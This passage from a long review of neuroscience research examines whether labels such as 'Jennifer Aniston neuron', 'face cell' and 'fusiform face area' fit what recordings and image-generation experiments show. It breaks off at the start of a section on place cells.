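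Hardly any cells therefore respond to around 50 items, the average. If a patient knows 10,000 things, cells in the small population would respond to about 260 of them and cells in the large one to about 10. The second figure drops to about six when Magyar and Collins allow for units that mix two neurons. By their fitted values, roughly seven-eighths of the units that responded to exactly one picture come from the large population, so a cell that looks selective in a short session is probably more selective than Waydo and colleagues' average suggests.

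Even so, Magyar and Collins consider the rarer responses too frequent for a code with one concept per cell. They think that a person may hold a million concepts in memory if individual episodes count as concepts, and 0.06% of a million is 600. But one picture may call up many memories at once, so they write

sparseness = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts

The 600 could mean that each cell codes for 600 concepts and one concept is active at a time. It could also mean that each cell codes for one concept and a picture activates 600 concepts, or anything in between. Response counts alone are not enough to tell which is right.

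Collins and Jin estimated that there were about 30 neurons within range for every one that the electrodes detected. If all of these silent cells belong to the large population, its sparseness falls to about one in 100,000, which is low enough for strict grandmother cells. That shows the hypothesis is possible, but it relies mostly on cells that nobody has recorded firing. Magyar and Collins also point out that sparseness depends on the kind of stimulus. A cell that almost never responds to famous people might respond to many pieces of music.

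### New associations and new stories

Other experiments keep a cell's preferred person or thing the same and change the context. A cell that codes for a person should respond to that person in any story, and to any word or phrase that refers to them. Quanta Magazine's *Concept Cells Help Your Brain Abstract Information and Build Memories* (2025) describes work from Pieter Roelfsema's group in which cells that fired to the name "Shrek" also fired to the pronoun "he" when it referred to Shrek. The pronoun doesn't look or sound like Shrek or his name, so only its meaning in the sentence can explain the response.

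The set of things that activate a cell can also grow. In 2015 Matias Ison, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Itzhak Fried taught patients to associate a person with an unrelated place by showing them pictures of the two together. Within a few trials, many cells that had fired only to one of the pair began to fire to the other as well, but not to other pictures. This supports the idea that learned association links a cell's triggers, because the experimenters created the association themselves. A list of what activates a cell therefore reflects the patient's memory at one time and can go out of date.

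Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe*, tested whether the response to the original person changes as well, using two stories that featured the same person or place. Of the neurons that responded to it, 97% responded in the same way in both stories while the patients were learning them, and 100% did so when the patients recalled them. The data came from nine patients in Argentina and the United Kingdom, according to Lab Manager's *Possible foundations of human intelligence observed for the first time*. The result is compatible with the 2015 experiment, because a cell can gain a new trigger while its response to the old one stays the same.

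In *Evidence of a completely different coding of memories in humans*, Quian Quiroga proposes that the brain remembers a meeting by activating one group of cells for the person, whatever the occasion, and other groups for details such as the place. He contrasts this with other animals and suggests that it may underlie people's capacity for abstract thought. The recordings support his account of human memory much better than his claims about other animals and abstract thought. The firing of hippocampal cells in rodents depends heavily on context, but most of that evidence comes from animals moving through an environment, whereas the human participants listened to stories about someone they knew. A fair comparison between species would need more similar tasks. The two stories also cover only a small part of the contexts in which a person might appear.

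If the cells for a person ignore context, other cells have to supply it. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) looked for such cells while patients compared pictures in a task that depended on context. They found separate populations for a picture's content and its context, and concluded that the two support memory for an item in its context through their coordinated activity. So far, this conclusion rests on recordings. The University of Bonn, where the team works, describes disrupting the interaction between these neurons as an important next step, to see whether a person then fails to retrieve the right memory.

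The same cell might still do something unrelated to concepts in a very different task. Elizabeth Buffalo, a neuroscientist at the University of Washington, raises the possibility in Quanta Magazine that a cell could act as a concept cell for Jennifer Aniston at one time and as a place cell at another. Changing the story around a familiar person doesn't test this possibility.

### People who look alike

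The things that activate a concept cell may be related by appearance rather than by association. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons in the human*, examined this by showing 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities, ten of each. The patients pressed a button whenever a photograph appeared twice in a row. Of the 1,577 sufficiently active neurons recorded, 155 responded more strongly to particular people, 53 to one person and 102 to several.

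To measure resemblance, Cao and colleagues ran the photographs through an artificial network trained to recognize faces. They used its internal activity to arrange the photographs on a two-dimensional map, with similar-looking faces close together. The network had no information about the celebrities' lives or careers. For 42 of the 102 neurons, all the people whose photographs activated the neuron fell within one region of the map, where faces shared features such as skin tone and eye shape.

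Resemblance and association are hard to separate, because patients who rated two celebrities as similar in appearance also tended to rate them as related in other ways. Cao and colleagues tested both as explanations for the responses of 62 cells. Resemblance alone accounted for 16 cells, association alone for six, both for 21 and neither for 19. So some cells fire to two people because they are associated, as with Aniston and Kudrow, but others fire to people who merely look alike.

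The strongest evidence for the visual explanation comes from faces of strangers, about whom the patients knew nothing. Cao and colleagues used celebrity faces to define each neuron's region on the map, and could test the 26 neurons whose region also contained strangers' faces. These neurons fired more to strangers inside their region than to those outside it. The map therefore predicted responses to new faces, although the difference was small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. Cells that grouped people by appearance also responded earlier than those that grouped them by association, at 264 milliseconds after a picture appeared compared with 387. Cao and colleagues suggest that the visual cells are an intermediate step between seeing a face and remembering a person. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* (2025) extended this account from faces to objects in general, using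 later recordings from 3,173 neurons.

Visual resemblance can't explain a cell that also fires to someone's written name, as the Halle Berry cell did. But both the 2005 study and the 2026 sleep study by Niediek and colleagues reported a matching response to a written name for only a minority of the responsive units. Resemblance could still explain the responses of the others.

The name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" correctly identifies what one kind of response depends on, but it wrongly implies that the cell responds to only one subject. "Concept cell" is a better name for cells that respond to names or pronouns as well as pictures, provided that the concept may include several associated people. The evidence does not yet justify that name for a cell tested only with photographs of faces, however selective the cell looks among a hundred pictures.

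## Face cells and face regions tested with other objects

Several properties besides being a face distinguish a face from a house or a hand. A face is round, has two dark spots above a dark line, and usually sits on top of a body. The viewer has also spent years telling similar faces apart. The researchers who named the fusiform face area and the monkey face patches compared faces with too few kinds of object to separate these properties. Later experimenters chose objects that share some of them with faces, to find out whether the brain handles faces by a separate rule or by the same rule as everything else.

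### Greebles and the fusiform face area

People usually recognize a chair just as a chair, but they recognize a face as a particular person's. The psychologists Isabel Gauthier and Michael Tarr suspected that the fusiform face area specializes in this finer kind of recognition, for any category in which the viewer is an expert. Almost everyone is an expert on faces, so a response to expertise would look like a response to faces. To separate the two, Gauthier and Tarr used Greebles, invented objects with a central body and several protrusions. Greebles in the same "family" share a body shape but differ in their smaller parts.

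In 1999 Gauthier, Tarr and their colleagues trained five people until they could identify an individual Greeble as quickly as its family. The average time to recognize an individual fell from 1,150 to 450 milliseconds. In fMRI scans before, during and after training, the volunteers compared pairs of Greebles or faces, some upright and some upside down. Turning a picture upside down keeps its lines and shading but removes much of the benefit of practice, so the researchers took the difference in brain activity between upright and inverted pictures as a sign of expertise. At first, this difference was much larger for faces than for Greebles in the right fusiform face area. By the end of training, the gap between faces and Greebles had shrunk sevenfold.

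A second test, in which people simply looked at Greebles, gave a less clear result. The peak response in the region was higher in trained than in untrained people, but the total response across the region was about the same. The researchers then found effects of expertise in the same region in people who knew a great deal about birds or cars. In *FFA*, Tarr and Gauthier (2000) reinterpreted the region's initials as "flexible fusiform area".

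One objection is that Greebles look like faces. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles*, recount how Brants and colleagues made this objection in 2011. Brants's group trained eight people and found a stronger response to upright than to inverted Greebles both before and after training. After training, all eight described Greebles as face-like. If resemblance to faces explains the response, Greebles give no reason to rename the region.

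Liu and colleagues reply that the 2011 study used a different training procedure. People trained that way took about twice as long to identify Greebles as people in Gauthier and Tarr's original training. Liu and colleagues also reviewed 18 articles that compared upright with inverted faces, about half of which reported no significant difference in the fusiform face area. This weakens the 1999 result as well as the 2011 one, since both relied on the same comparison.

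In their own experiment, Liu and colleagues gave eight students the original training and eight the other version, using lopsided Greebles that should look less like faces. After training, the region's response to Greebles increased only in the first group. In that group, seeing Greebles also affected the response to faces shown immediately afterwards, as expected if Greebles and faces draw on some of the same cells. These results support the expertise account, but groups of eight are too small to settle the matter.

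Burns, Arnold and Bukach (2019), in *P-curving the fusiform face area*, pooled the published studies of expertise to check whether selective reporting could explain the results. Real effects tend to produce many very small p-values, whereas selective reporting produces a cluster just below the usual cut-off of 0.05. Burns and colleagues concluded that the fusiform face area responds to expertise, and that the failed replications do not negate this evidence.

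In *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis* (2023), Nancy Kanwisher, who had named the region, and her coauthors Gupta and Dobs found that artificial networks trained to sort objects in general were a better starting point for learning fine distinctions than networks trained to recognize faces. A brain learning to tell cars apart would therefore do better building on its general object system than on its face system. This is a good reason to doubt that expertise should recruit a face region, but it doesn't outweigh measurements suggesting that it does. Those measurements make it hard to claim that the region responds only to faces, though they don't show that it performs the same function for cars as for faces.

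In 2001, James Haxby and his colleagues measured the pattern of fMRI activity across the underside of the temporal lobe while people looked at faces, cats and several kinds of man-made object. Each category produced its own pattern, and the researchers could still identify the category when they left out the areas that responded to it most strongly. Even within an area that responded most to one category, the patterns distinguished among the others. So information about faces extends beyond the face area, which also contains information about other objects. Like any decoding result, this doesn't show that the brain uses the information.

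Because fMRI averages over many cells, the information about objects could come from a minority of object cells scattered among face cells. Microwire recordings from the middle of the fusiform gyrus in two people make a large minority unlikely, at least near the wires. *A tight relationship between BOLD fMRI activation/deactivation and increase/decrease in single neuron responses* (2025) reports that 51 of 52 visually responsive neurons in one person, and 110 of 127 in the other, distinguished faces from objects. The pictures changed six times a second and every fifth one showed a face, so the researchers looked for firing that changed 1.2 times a second. This test also counts neurons that fired less to faces than to objects, so a neuron called "face-selective" here doesn't necessarily prefer faces.

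### One direction in face space

In monkeys, some cells in the face patch AM (anterior medial), near the front of the temporal lobe, respond to only a few individuals, whichever way the head is turned. They look like a monkey's version of the Jennifer Aniston neuron. *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (Chang and Tsao, 2017) tested whether such cells stand for individuals.

Chang and Tsao began by describing faces with numbers. On each of 200 photographs, they marked 58 points that capture the shape of the face. They then warped the photographs so that these points lined up, which left only differences in appearance apart from shape, such as complexion. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, reduced shape and appearance to 25 numbers each, so every face became a point in a 50-dimensional "face space". They generated 2,000 new faces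 from this space and recorded the responses of 205 cells in two monkeys, some in AM and others in patches farther back.

A simple rule described the cells well:

r = c · f + c₀

Here r is the firing rate, f is the list of 50 numbers for a face, c is a list of 50 weights and c₀ is a constant. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. The weights define the cell's preferred axis, the direction in face space along which its firing rises. Suppose that only face width (w) and hairline height (h) matter, both measured from the average face, and that r = 20 + 4w + 4h. A wide face with a low hairline (w = 2, h = −1) and a narrow face with a high one (w = −1, h = 2) both produce 24 spikes per second, although they look different.

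A cell that stood for one person would instead fire most to that person's face, and less the further another face departed from it in any direction. Among faces that differ only at right angles to the preferred axis, its response would peak at the face closest to that person's, whereas a cell tuned to the axis would respond equally to all of them. Chang and Tsao found almost no peak, even in cells that responded to very few faces. Only a few faces lay far enough along those cells' preferred axes to make them fire, which also explained why the faces that did so often bore no obvious resemblance to each other.

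In 32 cells that Chang and Tsao examined more closely, the axis model explained 57% of the variation in responses to new faces, against 42% for a model based on distance from one preferred face. Noise in the recordings limited what any model could explain to a little over 70%. They then used the axis model to make a riskier prediction. They calculated a cell's axis while still recording from it and generated faces that looked very different but should all produce the same response, and the cell's responses matched the prediction. The 205 cells together carried enough information to pick the right face out of 40 about 75% of the time.

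Rossion and Taubert (2017), in *Commentary: The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain*, object that hardly anyone had seriously believed in one cell per face, since researchers had long proposed that many cells jointly represent each individual. This is a fair criticism of the press coverage, but it doesn't undermine the study's main finding. A population of cells could also represent individuals if each cell preferred one face and responded partly to similar ones, and the study's tailor-made faces are evidence against that arrangement.

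These cells can still be called "face cells", but not cells for a particular individual. However, after an initial screening, Chang and Tsao tested the cells only with faces, so the results don't show whether the axis also applies to other objects.

### Paper bags and illusory faces

Natural scenes offer a harder test than pictures of isolated objects. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, used implanted electrode arrays to record from face patches in two monkeys. With isolated pictures, the name "face cells" seemed accurate. In a patch called ML (middle lateral), the average selectivity index for faces over other objects exceeded 0.6 in both monkeys, and bodies drew only weak responses. The researchers then showed large scenes and shifted them between presentations, so that each part of the scene fell in turn on the small area of the visual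 field where stimuli activate the cells.

When something hid a person's face, the cells in ML responded more to the place where the face should have been than to the rest of the scene. They did the same when people wore masks or had baskets or paper bags over their heads. Arcaro and colleagues also edited pictures to include the same object twice, once above a body and once elsewhere, and the cells responded more to the copy above the body. When a face was clearly visible, a body made no difference to the response.

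The researchers rotated headless bodies to test whether the cells responded to any body below the spot they monitor. The response was strongest when the missing head would have fallen on that spot, whichever way the body pointed. But the cells also responded to feet, especially those of upside-down bodies, so the end of a body may be enough to trigger a response.

The selectivity index was accurate for the isolated objects used to measure it, but it could not predict these responses. One could keep the name by saying that the cells signal that a face is likely to be present. If so, they should respond more to objects that look more like faces.

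Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, tested this with photographs of everyday objects in which people see faces, an illusion called pareidolia. They recorded from 371 sites in eight monkeys while showing 100 of these photographs, each matched with a photograph of the same kind of object without an apparent face. Face-selective sites responded more to the illusory faces than to the matched objects, and sites with a stronger preference for real faces tended to have a stronger preference for illusory ones.

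People's ratings of how easily they saw a face in each of 200 pictures explained almost none of the variation in the cells' responses, about 0% in the central part of the inferotemporal cortex and 2% in the anterior part. Combining all the sites in a region raised the figures only to 2.5% and 6.7%. These results count against the idea that the cells detect anything face-like, although the earlier results fit it.

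Sharma and colleagues then cut each picture into quarters and rearranged them. People found it much harder to see a face, but the cells still preferred the pictures that had originally contained one. When the researchers showed single quarters, those containing the "eyes" accounted for most of the preference. Such a quarter shows only part of an object, perhaps a knob or a bottle cap. The cells therefore seem to respond to features that faces share with many other things, rather than to the arrangement that makes people see a face.

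The comparison crosses species, since the ratings came from people and the recordings from monkeys. Monkeys look longer at such pictures, as they would at faces, but nobody knows whether the same ones look like faces to them. Tests with real faces avoid this problem. *Local features drive identity responses in macaque anterior face patches* (2022) describes an experiment that swapped eyes, mouths, heads and bodies between photographs of monkeys. Cells responded mostly to individual parts and rarely to particular combinations.

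*The neural basis of face pareidolia with human intracerebral recordings* (2025) reports that in people, face-like objects evoked responses at mostly the same sites as real faces did, but the responses were considerably weaker. This result doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because an object that looks like a face also has eye-like parts.

### Predicting face selectivity from other objects

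If face cells respond to features that many objects have, their responses to non-faces should help predict their responses to faces. Most researchers had ignored the responses to non-faces because they were weak. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for “face cells” is not face-specific*, recorded responses to hundreds of objects in and around the face patches and found that the responses differed consistently from object to object. They could predict how strongly a cell would prefer faces from its responses to non-faces alone.

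Features from artificial networks accounted for this relationship better than color and simple shape, which did not explain it. Networks trained to recognize objects in general worked better than ones trained to recognize faces. Vinken and colleagues concluded that each cell has a preferred direction in a space that contains all objects. Chang and Tsao's axis would then run through oranges and clocks as well as faces, and a "face cell" would be a cell whose axis happens to point toward faces.

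The cells do fire more to faces, but this reading casts doubt on the name's implication that they code for faces. A thermometer similarly gives higher readings in deserts without being a desert detector. The argument has a gap, however, because a single axis might predict how much a cell prefers faces in general without predicting which faces it prefers.

### A code that switches after 100 milliseconds

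In *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, published in March 2026, Yuelin Shi, Doris Tsao and colleagues fitted separate axes for faces and for objects. They showed monkeys 1,525 human faces and 1,392 other objects, each for 150 milliseconds, while the animals kept their eyes on a spot. In the sessions they describe most fully, they recorded 310 visually responsive cells in ML and 153 in AM. Just over half of these cells preferred faces by even a lenient standard, a d′ of at least 0.2, compared with 97% in the 2006 recordings. The researchers suggest that the share was lower because the new probes, which record from hundreds of contacts at once, pick up many cells a single electrode would miss, and because parts of the probes extended beyond the patch.

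Shi and colleagues described the pictures using AlexNet, an artificial network trained to classify objects in general. They took 4,096 numbers per picture from one of its later layers and reduced them to 60 with principal component analysis. For each cell, they then used linear regression to find the 60 weights that best predicted the cell's firing from those numbers. They fitted the weights separately to the responses to objects, which gave an "object axis", and to the responses to faces, which gave a "face axis". They tested each axis on pictures left out of the fitting.

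If a cell applies one rule to everything, its face axis and object axis should match. They did not match when responses were averaged over the full response period, from 50 to 220 milliseconds. The main analysis covered 151 ML cells whose responses both kinds of axis could partly predict. Nearly all their object axes pointed toward the part of the space where faces lie, but their face axes pointed in many directions. Neither axis explained any of the variation in a cell's responses to the other category.

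The explanation emerged when the researchers refitted the axes in windows of 20 milliseconds:

| Time after the picture appears (ML) | Response to non-face objects | Response to faces |
|---|---|---|
| 50–100 ms | Follows the object axis | Follows nearly the same axis |
| After about 100 ms | Still follows the object axis | The face axis reverses in the main dimensions, and the cells become sensitive to new facial details |

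A typical cell at first fires most to the faces that differ most clearly from other objects, but a few hundredths of a second later it fires least to those same faces. The face axis clearly reversed in 62% of the cells in ML and, slightly later, in 57% of those in AM. The cells switched almost together, in less than 20 milliseconds.

Faces occupy a small part of the space of all objects, and a line fitted to a small cluster of points can slope differently from one fitted to the rest, even if a single rule produced both. To test for this artifact, Shi and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 126 most face-selective artificial units in the AlexNet layer that the numbers came from. Each of these units has, by construction, one axis for all pictures. Their face and object axes were correlated, so the method can detect a single axis when there is one.

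Real neurons are noisier than artificial units and may depend on features that AlexNet lacks, so this control alone is not decisive. The timing is stronger evidence, because the two axes matched at 90 milliseconds but not at 130, even though the pictures and the cells were the same. A quirk of the picture set would have affected both times.

The researchers also ruled out that any strong response triggers the switch. The 100 most effective objects drew a response about 1.3 times as strong as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered it. Monkey faces triggered it reliably, dog faces less consistently, and illusory faces had a weaker effect.

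After the switch, the cells carry more information about which face the monkey is seeing. Shi and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct faces from the cells' activity. With enough cells, reconstructions from late activity were more accurate than those from early activity, although early activity did better with only a few cells. A decoder trained on early activity failed completely on late activity, and vice versa. Researchers use the same cross-decoding test to compare two tasks, but here it distinguishes two moments in the response to one picture.

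These results largely reconcile the general and face-specific accounts. Vinken and colleagues' single axis describes the cells' responses to objects throughout and their first response to faces, while the face-specific account describes their later response to faces. Earlier researchers had usually averaged over the whole response, which mixed the two codes. A label based on such an average can be wrong about both, so researchers need to specify which part of the response they mean when they claim that a cell codes for something. Work on familiarity had already hinted that the code changes over time. In *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* (2024), Tsao's group found that the axis for familiar faces departs from the one for unfamiliar faces only late in the response.

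It is less clear how specific the second code is to faces. Shi and colleagues found that many neurons outside the face patches also change their axis in response to their own preferred kind of picture, though usually less strongly and less consistently. Much of the inferotemporal cortex may make this switch, with faces as the clearest case.

Shi and colleagues interpret the switch as a change from detecting that a face is present to working out whose it is. In The Transmitter's *Switching neural code may solve ongoing face-recognition debate* (2026), Johannes Fahrenfort, a psychologist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, calls the discovery a clear advance but doubts that interpretation. He argues that the switch could equally reflect a change in how the brain organizes what it sees or in what the monkey consciously experiences. Shi replies that these may describe the same event at different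 levels, and that the better reconstructions point to discrimination between faces.

The reconstructions show that the late activity contains more information about identity, but not that the monkeys use it to tell faces apart. The monkeys only had to look at a spot, not report seeing a face or distinguish one from another. Electrical stimulation of face patches can distort how faces look, which links the cells to perception but does not separate the effects of the early code from those of the late one. Shi hopes to train monkeys to report when they see a face. Tsao predicts that an ambiguous picture, such as a burnt piece of toast, will trigger the switch when the viewer sees a face in it. That prediction would be wrong if the switch also occurred when the viewer saw only toast.

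## Searching millions of images and generating new ones

Experimenters who choose objects such as Greebles or paper bags can test only what they think of, and the picture that activates a cell most might be one that nobody would think to try. Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, calculate that a patch of 100 by 100 black or white pixels can form about 10³⁰¹⁰ different pictures. Researchers now use artificial networks to search far more of these pictures than they could show to an animal or a person.

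Researchers first record neurons' responses to a few hundred or a few thousand pictures. They then run the same pictures through an artificial network, usually one that can already recognize objects, and fit weights that predict the responses from the network's internal activity. Shi and colleagues did this with AlexNet.

If the model also predicts responses accurately for pictures that weren't used to fit it, the researchers can use it in place of the brain. They can run millions of photographs through it, or have a second network, called a generator, adjust an image until the predicted response stops rising.

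The last step is to show the winning images to a subject and measure the brain's actual response. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports that images designed to activate a particular visual region reliably did so when shown to people in a scanner.

### A search through 3.45 million photographs

In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* (2021), Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues used such models to look for evidence against three names: the fusiform face area, the extrastriate body area and the parahippocampal place area. Nancy Kanwisher, who had named the face area, was one of the researchers. The team scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing them each of 185 photographs at least 20 times.

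The models' predictions for new photographs and new people had an average correlation of 0.82 with the measured responses. Predictions by ten professors who study these areas reached 0.77, and volunteers' ratings of how much each picture looked like a face, body or place reached 0.64. The gap was wider among pictures of the same category, with 0.39 for the models, 0.23 for the professors and 0.12 for the volunteers. The models had therefore picked up differences that the areas' names don't describe.

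Ratan Murty and colleagues decided in advance to reject the claim that the face area is selective for faces if any of the pictures that activated it most were not faces. They ran 3,450,194 photographs through the models and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted responses for each area. All of them belonged to the expected category, as did 200 more sampled from the top 100,000. About 600,000 of the photographs came from a collection that contained only faces, which could have crowded out everything else. When the researchers removed that collection, all of the top 5,000 for the face area still contained faces.

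Researchers locate the face area by its preference for faces, so Ratan Murty and colleagues checked whether selecting for that preference would guarantee this result. They selected units in AlexNet by the same kind of preference, fitted a model to them and repeated the search. This time, 85% of the top pictures were not faces. The method can therefore show that a name is wrong, which makes the result for the face area more convincing.

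The researchers planned to scan people looking at any counterexamples, but they found none, so they skipped this last step. They would have missed any picture that activates the face area if the model wrongly predicted a weak response to it. They warn that their networks generalize poorly from photographs to line drawings, and probably also fail on faces implied only by context. The covered heads that activated monkey face cells are one example.

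The search supports a response claim about photographs, but it doesn't show that the area has a special way of processing faces. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* (Khosla and Wehbe, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that the area has one. The researchers trained networks from scratch to predict fMRI responses to natural scenes, without labels for what the scenes contained. The network for the face area still developed detectors for heads, and the network for an area named after written words developed detectors for signboards. When the researchers repeated the training without any pictures of each area's preferred category, most of the selectivity remained.

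An area's responses to other things can therefore predict much of its preference for faces, as Vinken and colleagues had found for monkey cells. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that these areas act as general filters for patterns that happen to be typical of faces, words or bodies. But fMRI is too slow to separate a cell's first response from a face-specific code that appears a tenth of a second later, so their result can't rule one out.

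### Evolving images from a cell's firing

Ponce and colleagues used the cell's own firing to guide the search, so they didn't need a predictive model. Their generator turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. They started with 40 random gray textures, showed each to a monkey for a tenth of a second and ranked them by how much the cell fired. They kept the lists behind the ten best pictures and made 30 new lists by mixing and randomly altering the old ones. They repeated this for up to 250 generations, over one to three hours.

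They ran the procedure 46 times in the inferotemporal cortex of six monkeys, and responses to the generated images rose significantly in 45 of the runs. In 25 runs, responses to the best generated image and the best ordinary picture differed significantly, and the generated image drew the stronger response in 24 of them. For one cell, which had responded most to monkeys' faces and bodies among 2,550 ordinary pictures, the procedure repeatedly produced a brown shape topped by a pinkish patch with dark spots. For other cells, it produced patterns that resembled no particular object.

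These images also helped predict the cells' responses to other pictures. Ponce and colleagues used AlexNet to find photographs that resembled a cell's final image, and the cell fired more to those than to dissimilar ones. They also checked the method in the primary visual cortex (V1), where cells prefer lines at particular angles. The generated images mostly contained lines at the angles that the cells preferred in a separate test.

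Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used this method to test the name "face cell". They took 39 images evolved from monkey face-patch cells that all had a selectivity index above 0.5. The images activated the cells about as strongly as faces did. The researchers then ran six online experiments asking people what they saw in the images. The table gives the results of two of them.

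| Pictures | People who said there was a face | Average rating for "faceness", from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
| Face photographs redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved from face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved from other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

One cell fired about 26 spikes per second to human faces and 64 to its evolved images. When people described one of these images in a single word, only 19% wrote "face". Most people still saw faces in the photographs the generator redrew, so its inability to produce realistic photographs isn't the main reason so few wrote "face".

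The face cells responded strongly to the evolved images, even though people gave those images low ratings for looking like faces. Among ordinary pictures, the cells tended to fire more to those rated as more face-like, with an average correlation of 0.44, so tests using only ordinary pictures would have seemed to support the name. Bardon and colleagues conclude that the cells respond to visual features that usually accompany faces, not to faces as a category.

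These results narrow what "face cell" can mean, but the name is still useful. The images evolved from face cells looked slightly more like faces than those from other cells. Monkeys may also see faces in them where people don't, and "monkey" was the most common description. The cells could still serve to detect faces if the features they respond to rarely occur together elsewhere in a monkey's life. Bardon and colleagues point out that testing this would require changing the cells' activity.

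### How the generator limits the answer

Ratan Murty and colleagues also generated images for the human face area, and theirs were easy to recognize as faces. Their choice of image generator may explain this as much as the fact that they studied a different species and averaged over a whole region. They used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of objects. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, found that BigGAN tends to produce something object-like even when the target is a different kind of picture. A search with BigGAN was therefore unlikely to find the sort of unrecognizable image that activated the monkey cells.

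Wang and Ponce compared BigGAN with the looser, more texture-like generator from the earlier experiments. They ran both at once, guided by the same recording site, in 154 sessions with two monkeys. In V1, the texture generator raised the response in all ten sessions and BigGAN in none. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two succeeded about equally often, in 67 and 65 of 106 sessions.

At one site there, the texture generator produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like creature standing on grass. The two images drew similar responses, and the bird's neck curved much like the brown surface. Someone who had used only BigGAN might have called this a bird cell. Wang and Ponce argue that such sites respond to small local features that can appear in many objects. Their evidence for this across all sites is statistically significant but modest. On one measure of similarity,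 pairs of images from the same site averaged 0.414, compared with 0.397 for pairs from different sites.

### Verbal descriptions of neurons in V1 and V4

A person still has to decide what matters about an image that activates a cell. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (May 2026) gave this job to a language model, much as AI researchers do when they label parts of other models. The team studied 438 cells in V1 and 205 in V4, an intermediate stage of visual processing, using predictive models fitted to recordings from monkeys.

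For each cell, the researchers ran 1.2 million photographs through the predictive model and took the 15 with the highest predicted responses. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote a detailed caption for each photograph, then summarized what the captions had in common. The researchers told it to use concrete visual terms, such as "a glossy dark sphere with a bright highlight" instead of "an eye". An image generator drew new pictures from the summary, and software shifted, rotated and resized them to suit the cell. Finally, the predictive model estimated how the cell would respond to the new pictures. For cells whose firing could drop well below its resting level, the researchers repeated the process with the 15 photographs that had the lowest predicted responses.

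A description passed if the predicted response to the best new picture ranked in the top 5% of predicted responses to the photographs, or in the bottom 5% for descriptions of what suppresses a cell. For comparison, the researchers made the same adjustments to random photographs.

| Area and direction | Cells tested | Passed with pictures drawn from the description | Passed with random photographs |
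|---|---|---|---|
| V4, raising the response | 205 | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, lowering the response | 166 | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, raising the response | 438 | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, lowering the response | 343 | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions clearly contain information about the cells. For V1, they mentioned the angle and spacing of lines, which decades of experiments had shown V1 cells respond to, although nobody had given the language model this information. But a description can pass even if about 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs would activate the cell more. With a cut-off at the top 1%, the pass rate fell to 84.4% in V4 and 80.6% in V1.

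What suppresses a V1 cell was the hardest thing to describe in words, and no description worked for 43% of the cells tested. Lad and colleagues suggest that a cell may be suppressed in many unrelated ways, which one description can't cover. Exact angles and spacings are also hard to put into words, and hard to draw from a description. The researchers tested only cells whose responses the predictive model could estimate reasonably well, which excluded 16% of the recorded cells in V1 and 48% in V4. The high pass rate in V4 therefore applies to only about half of the cells recorded there.

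A more serious limitation is that Lad and colleagues didn't show the new pictures to a monkey. They used the same predictive model of V4 to choose the photographs and to score the new pictures. If the model overestimated a cell's response to shiny round things, the description would mention them and the new pictures would still score well. The language model, the image generator and the V4 model were also trained on overlapping collections of photographs, so they may share errors.

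In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) compared their models' predictions with recorded responses to photographs left out of the fitting. The photograph with the highest predicted response for a cell usually drew one of its strongest recorded responses. A second model with a different design made largely similar predictions about which images would activate or suppress the V4 cells. These checks make it less likely that the descriptions reflect quirks of one model, but they can't replace recordings of responses to the new pictures.

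### What the strongest image leaves out

Correctly predicting which image excites a cell most still describes only one point on its tuning curve. Franke and colleagues found that many cells in V1 and V4 fire steadily at rest, and that one feature raises this rate while a different one lowers it. In between, firing changes roughly in proportion to how closely an image resembles one or the other. A name based only on the images that excite a cell most would leave out the feature that lowers its firing.

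The image that activates a cell most strongly also doesn't show which changes the cell tolerates. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* compared two kinds of variation on the best image for a cell in mouse V1. Some images differed considerably from the best image but still activated the cell strongly. Images made by random alterations were closer to the best image, pixel by pixel, but drew only 55% as much activity.

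The apparent shape of a tuning curve depends on where the experimenter samples it. After evolving images with BigGAN, Wang and Ponce varied the final image in small steps along many directions and examined the directions that significantly changed the response. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of these curves rose to a peak and fell again, while 12% kept rising or falling. When the search had been less successful, the figures were 25% and 36%. A cell that seems to respond more and more strongly along an axis may therefore have a peak beyond the images tested. Chang and Tsao's axis model predicts how face cells respond within the range of faces used in their experiments, but the responses need not follow the same straight line outside that range.

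## Place cells in tasks about smell, sound and time

Most experiments on face cells changed the pictures and kept the task the same, but testing place cells required changing the task. When a rat wanders around a box looking for crumbs, its position is almost the only thing that changes, so a cell that could also respond to smells, sounds or elapsed time would look like a pure place cell. Researchers therefore began giving animals tasks in which something other than position mattered.

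### A new map for each room

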